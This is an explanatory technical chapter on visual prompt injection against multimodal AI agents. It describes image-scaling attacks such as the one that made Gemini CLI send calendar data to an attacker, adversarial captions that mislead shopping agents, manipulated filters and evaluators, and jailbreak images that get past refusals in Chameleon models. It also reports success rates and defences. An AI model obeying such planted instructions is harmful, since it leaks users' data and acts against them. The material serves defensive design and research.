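With a language-model agent, the hidden picture can contain written instructions. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes an attack by the security company Trail of Bits on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. A user gave the assistant a harmless-looking picture. The system shrank it, which made a planted instruction readable, and the assistant sent data from the user's calendar to the attacker's email address.

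Two other conditions made this possible. The command-line tool had no preview, so the user never saw the shrunken picture. The researchers had connected the assistant to Zapier, a service that links applications, with default settings that approved every tool call without asking the user.

The hidden instructions also worked on Google Assistant, Gemini's web interface, the agent service Genspark and Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture instead of the version the model received, so checking it gave false reassurance.

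Trail of Bits advises against relying on a less vulnerable scaling method, since attacks aren't limited to the common methods. It recommends limiting upload size instead of shrinking images. If a system must transform a picture, it should show the user the result, and text in a picture should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's approval. Black Hat's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a conference talk abstract, lists audio conversion and dithering as other steps that can expose hidden instructions. A designer who adds dithering to protect a classifier should therefore check whether it exposes such instructions in pictures that an agent will read.

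### Text that is readable only when small

More recent work supports the warning against relying on a particular scaling method. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used an image generator to work large letters into textures such as leaves or woven cloth. At full size, the texture hides the letters from a model. Shrinking the picture averages out the fine detail but preserves the letters, because they consist of broad areas of light and dark.

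An attack counted as successful if a model failed to report the text in a picture at 512 × 512 pixels but reported it after the picture was shrunk to 64 × 64. Across four commercial models, the attack succeeded with 59% of 300 pictures. The test didn't measure whether people could read the text at full size. In a separate test on another model, area scaling lowered the success rate only from 68% to 67%, and a median filter did no better.

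The danger is limited because the attack needs severe shrinking. Its success rate fell to 18% at 128 × 128 pixels and 7% at 224 × 224. A web agent running on Gemini 3 Flash also rarely acted on the hidden instruction, noticing it in 68% of cases but doing something related to it in only 4% (12 of 300). Pictures from a simpler method led to seven such cases, a difference that could be due to chance.

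A detector called ScaleGuard worked better than changing the scaling method. It has a model read the picture at full size and in nine shrunken versions, and rejects the picture if text consistently appears only in the shrunken ones. This lowered attack success from 61.4% to 24.3%. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the image generator on pictures that had evaded the detector, the new attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it. The detector rejected none of 110 ordinary pictures. However, the model must read every picture ten times, and attackers could adapt further than this single round of retraining.

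### Captions that turn a picture into an instruction

Replacing a picture with a written description is also coarsening, since many pictures have the same description. The agent no longer receives slight changes to pixels directly, but those changes can still affect the words it reads, because the captioning model processes the original picture.

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 tasks on simulated shopping, classified-advertising and discussion sites. The attacker was an ordinary site user who could alter one picture, such as a photograph of a product they were selling. The picture covered less than 5% of the page, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 steps out of 256. The attacker's goals included making the agent choose their product or report a false price.

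The table gives results for agents running on GPT-4o. All the agents saw the page as a screenshot, and some also received captions.

| Source of captions | How the attacker altered the picture | Captions that served the attacker | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Separate captioning model | Followed gradients through that model | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o itself | Used other, public image models | 38% | 19% |
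| No captions | Used other, public image models | – | 10% |

The separate captioning model made the agent most vulnerable. Its parameters were public, so the attacker could search for pixel changes that would produce almost any caption. One caption described a jet ski accurately, then added that it was the cheapest item on the page and that the agent should ignore the listed price. The captioning model thus gave an attacker who could change only pixels much of the power of one who could write text directly on the page. Attackers who could write text reached their goals 40% of the time.

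The first row of the table isn't directly comparable with the others, because that attacker knew more about the model. The attacks in the other two rows used the same method, and adding captions still nearly doubled its success. The agents received captions in addition to the screenshot, though, so these results don't show what would happen if captions replaced it. An agent without the screenshot would have nothing to compare a false caption with.

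Telling the agent to trust the picture when it disagreed with the text did not reduce successful attacks. Having GPT-4o describe each picture separately and override conflicting captions reduced them to nearly zero, but this required many extra model calls because 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures. It also relied on the model's own captions, which the attacker could corrupt 38% of the time.

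Limiting captions to a fixed list of labels would keep out added instructions, as with other typed answers, but not false labels.

### Filters and checkers that read the planted text first

A language model that filters or summarises a page has to read any planted instruction before the agent does, and it may follow the instruction or pass it on. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text in the captioning test, attack success fell only from 31% to 27.5%, or about seven tasks in 200. Many of the false captions were plain statements, which survive paraphrasing. Unlike Zhan and colleagues, Wu and colleagues did not adapt the attack to the defence.

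A summariser reads the attacker's text before deciding what to leave out, so an attacker could put a false bank account number on a page and claim it is the one detail every summary must include. The agent can't tell from the summary that a stranger wrote this detail, as it could from the original page, and may trust it more because it came from another part of the agent's own system.

The harm an attacker can do by manipulating a filter depends on the form of the filter's output. A filter that writes new text can pass on anything the attacker wants. FocusAgent's filter can only select lines, so it can't invent a sentence, but an attacker might get it to drop the line of a product page that mentions a safety recall. Deleting single words is riskier than deleting whole lines, because removing "not" from "do not pay this invoice" reverses its meaning. A test that checks only whether injected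 instructions survive the filter would miss these attacks, because they work by removing true information.

Adding a second model to check the first one's work can also backfire. Wu and colleagues added an evaluator to the captioning agent. This model reviews what the agent did, then either accepts the result or writes advice for a second attempt. They ran the agent with false captions reaching the acting model, the evaluator, or both:

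| Which model received the false captions | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---:|
| Acting model, with no evaluator | 31% |
| Acting model only | 25% |
| Evaluator only | 8% |
| Both | 36% |

The evaluator helped when its own information hadn't been tampered with. When it read the same false captions as the acting model, it accepted more harmful results, rejected some harmless ones and wrote advice that helped the attacker. A checker that reads the same page as the agent will usually get the same false information. Letting the agent try again also gives the attacker another chance. The pattern was the same for agents that used a model to score several possible actions. Attacks on them succeeded 26% of the time when the scoring model had accurate captions and 38% of the time when it didn't.

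### Discrete codes block the gradient, not the attacker

The rounding inside an image tokenizer interrupts the gradient that most attacks follow. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) tested how much this protected Chameleon, a family of Meta models that turns each picture into 1,024 codes. Their attacker was the user, who could submit any picture and wanted the model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse.

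They trained two small networks to imitate the tokenizer without its rounding step, and used each to search for pictures that would make the model comply with 80 harmful requests. One network produced internal signals that need not match any real code, and the other produced a probability for every code on the tokenizer's list.

| Network used in the search | Success when it replaced the tokenizer | Success through the real tokenizer |
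|---|---:|---:|
| Produces free internal signals | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Produces probabilities for real codes | 71.3% | 47.5% |

The first row shows that discrete codes can completely block an attack that doesn't account for them. The second shows that a better-adapted attack succeeds 47.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the same requests without an attack. That 47.5% may be too low, because the search used the imitation to calculate both the model's answer and the gradient. Athalye and colleagues had found that this makes attacks weaker than using the real rounding for the answer.

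Rando and colleagues conclude that pictures are more effective than optimised text, which succeeded on 63.8% of requests. The pictures did better than the text with the imitation in place, but worse through the real tokenizer. The attack pictures also failed to transfer to other models.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that an attacker who can make only slight changes to an ordinary picture doesn't need access to the language model that uses the tokenizer's output. They altered a photograph of a train so that its features before rounding resembled those of a picture of a panda, and the language model described a panda. Many systems can share one public tokenizer, so a single altered picture might mislead all of them.

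The adversarial training that made the UniTok classifier more robust also made the language model that uses UniTok more robust, but less accurate on ordinary pictures. Before the training, the model answered 66.9% of questions correctly on ordinary pictures and 10.0% under an attack with a budget of 2 on the 255-point scale. Afterwards, it answered 62.5% correctly without the attack and 45.2% with it.

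Some tokenizers come with a decoder that turns codes back into a picture, so a system could show users what the model received. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that this would reveal only some attacks. When they made one picture's features resemble another's, the decoded picture visibly shifted towards the other picture. When they aimed directly for a wrong label, the classifier was fooled but the decoded picture still looked like the original, so a preview would not have alerted the user.

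### Four questions to ask about a coarsening step

1. Can fixed code do the job? A designer can work out exactly which pixels a scaling program uses, but nobody can do this for a captioning model. Learned denoisers for robot sensors lost most or all of their benefit once attackers knew about them. If the step needs a learned model, the tester should attack that model together with the agent, and ordinary software should restrict its output to numbers or fixed choices where the task allows. Fixed code needs checking too, since two libraries may use the same name for a safe method and an unsafe one.

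2. Does the output match what a person would see? If someone approves pictures or pages before the agent uses them, the system should show them the coarsened version, beside the original if possible. If nobody is watching, a program can compare the two, as ScaleGuard does. The tester should look for missing information as well as added text.

3. Can the step act on anything? It should have no tools, no access to private data it doesn't need, and no way to write to the agent's memory except through its checked output. This is the same isolation that protects a reading model. It also limits the harm from ordinary software flaws, like the low-privilege account in Howard's example.

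4. Does the step fail closed? Failing closed means that if the step crashes, runs out of time or returns something outside the permitted format, the agent receives nothing from that source. A system that falls back on the raw page fails open, and an attacker could trigger this deliberately, perhaps with a page too long for the filter to process. Failing closed lets an attacker stop the agent from working instead, and Quiring and colleagues preferred repairing pictures to detecting attacks partly because a system has to cope with every picture it rejects. A web assistant can tell its user that it couldn't read a page. A moving robot needs a safe response to a missing reading, and its designers should test that response as carefully as the coarsening itself.
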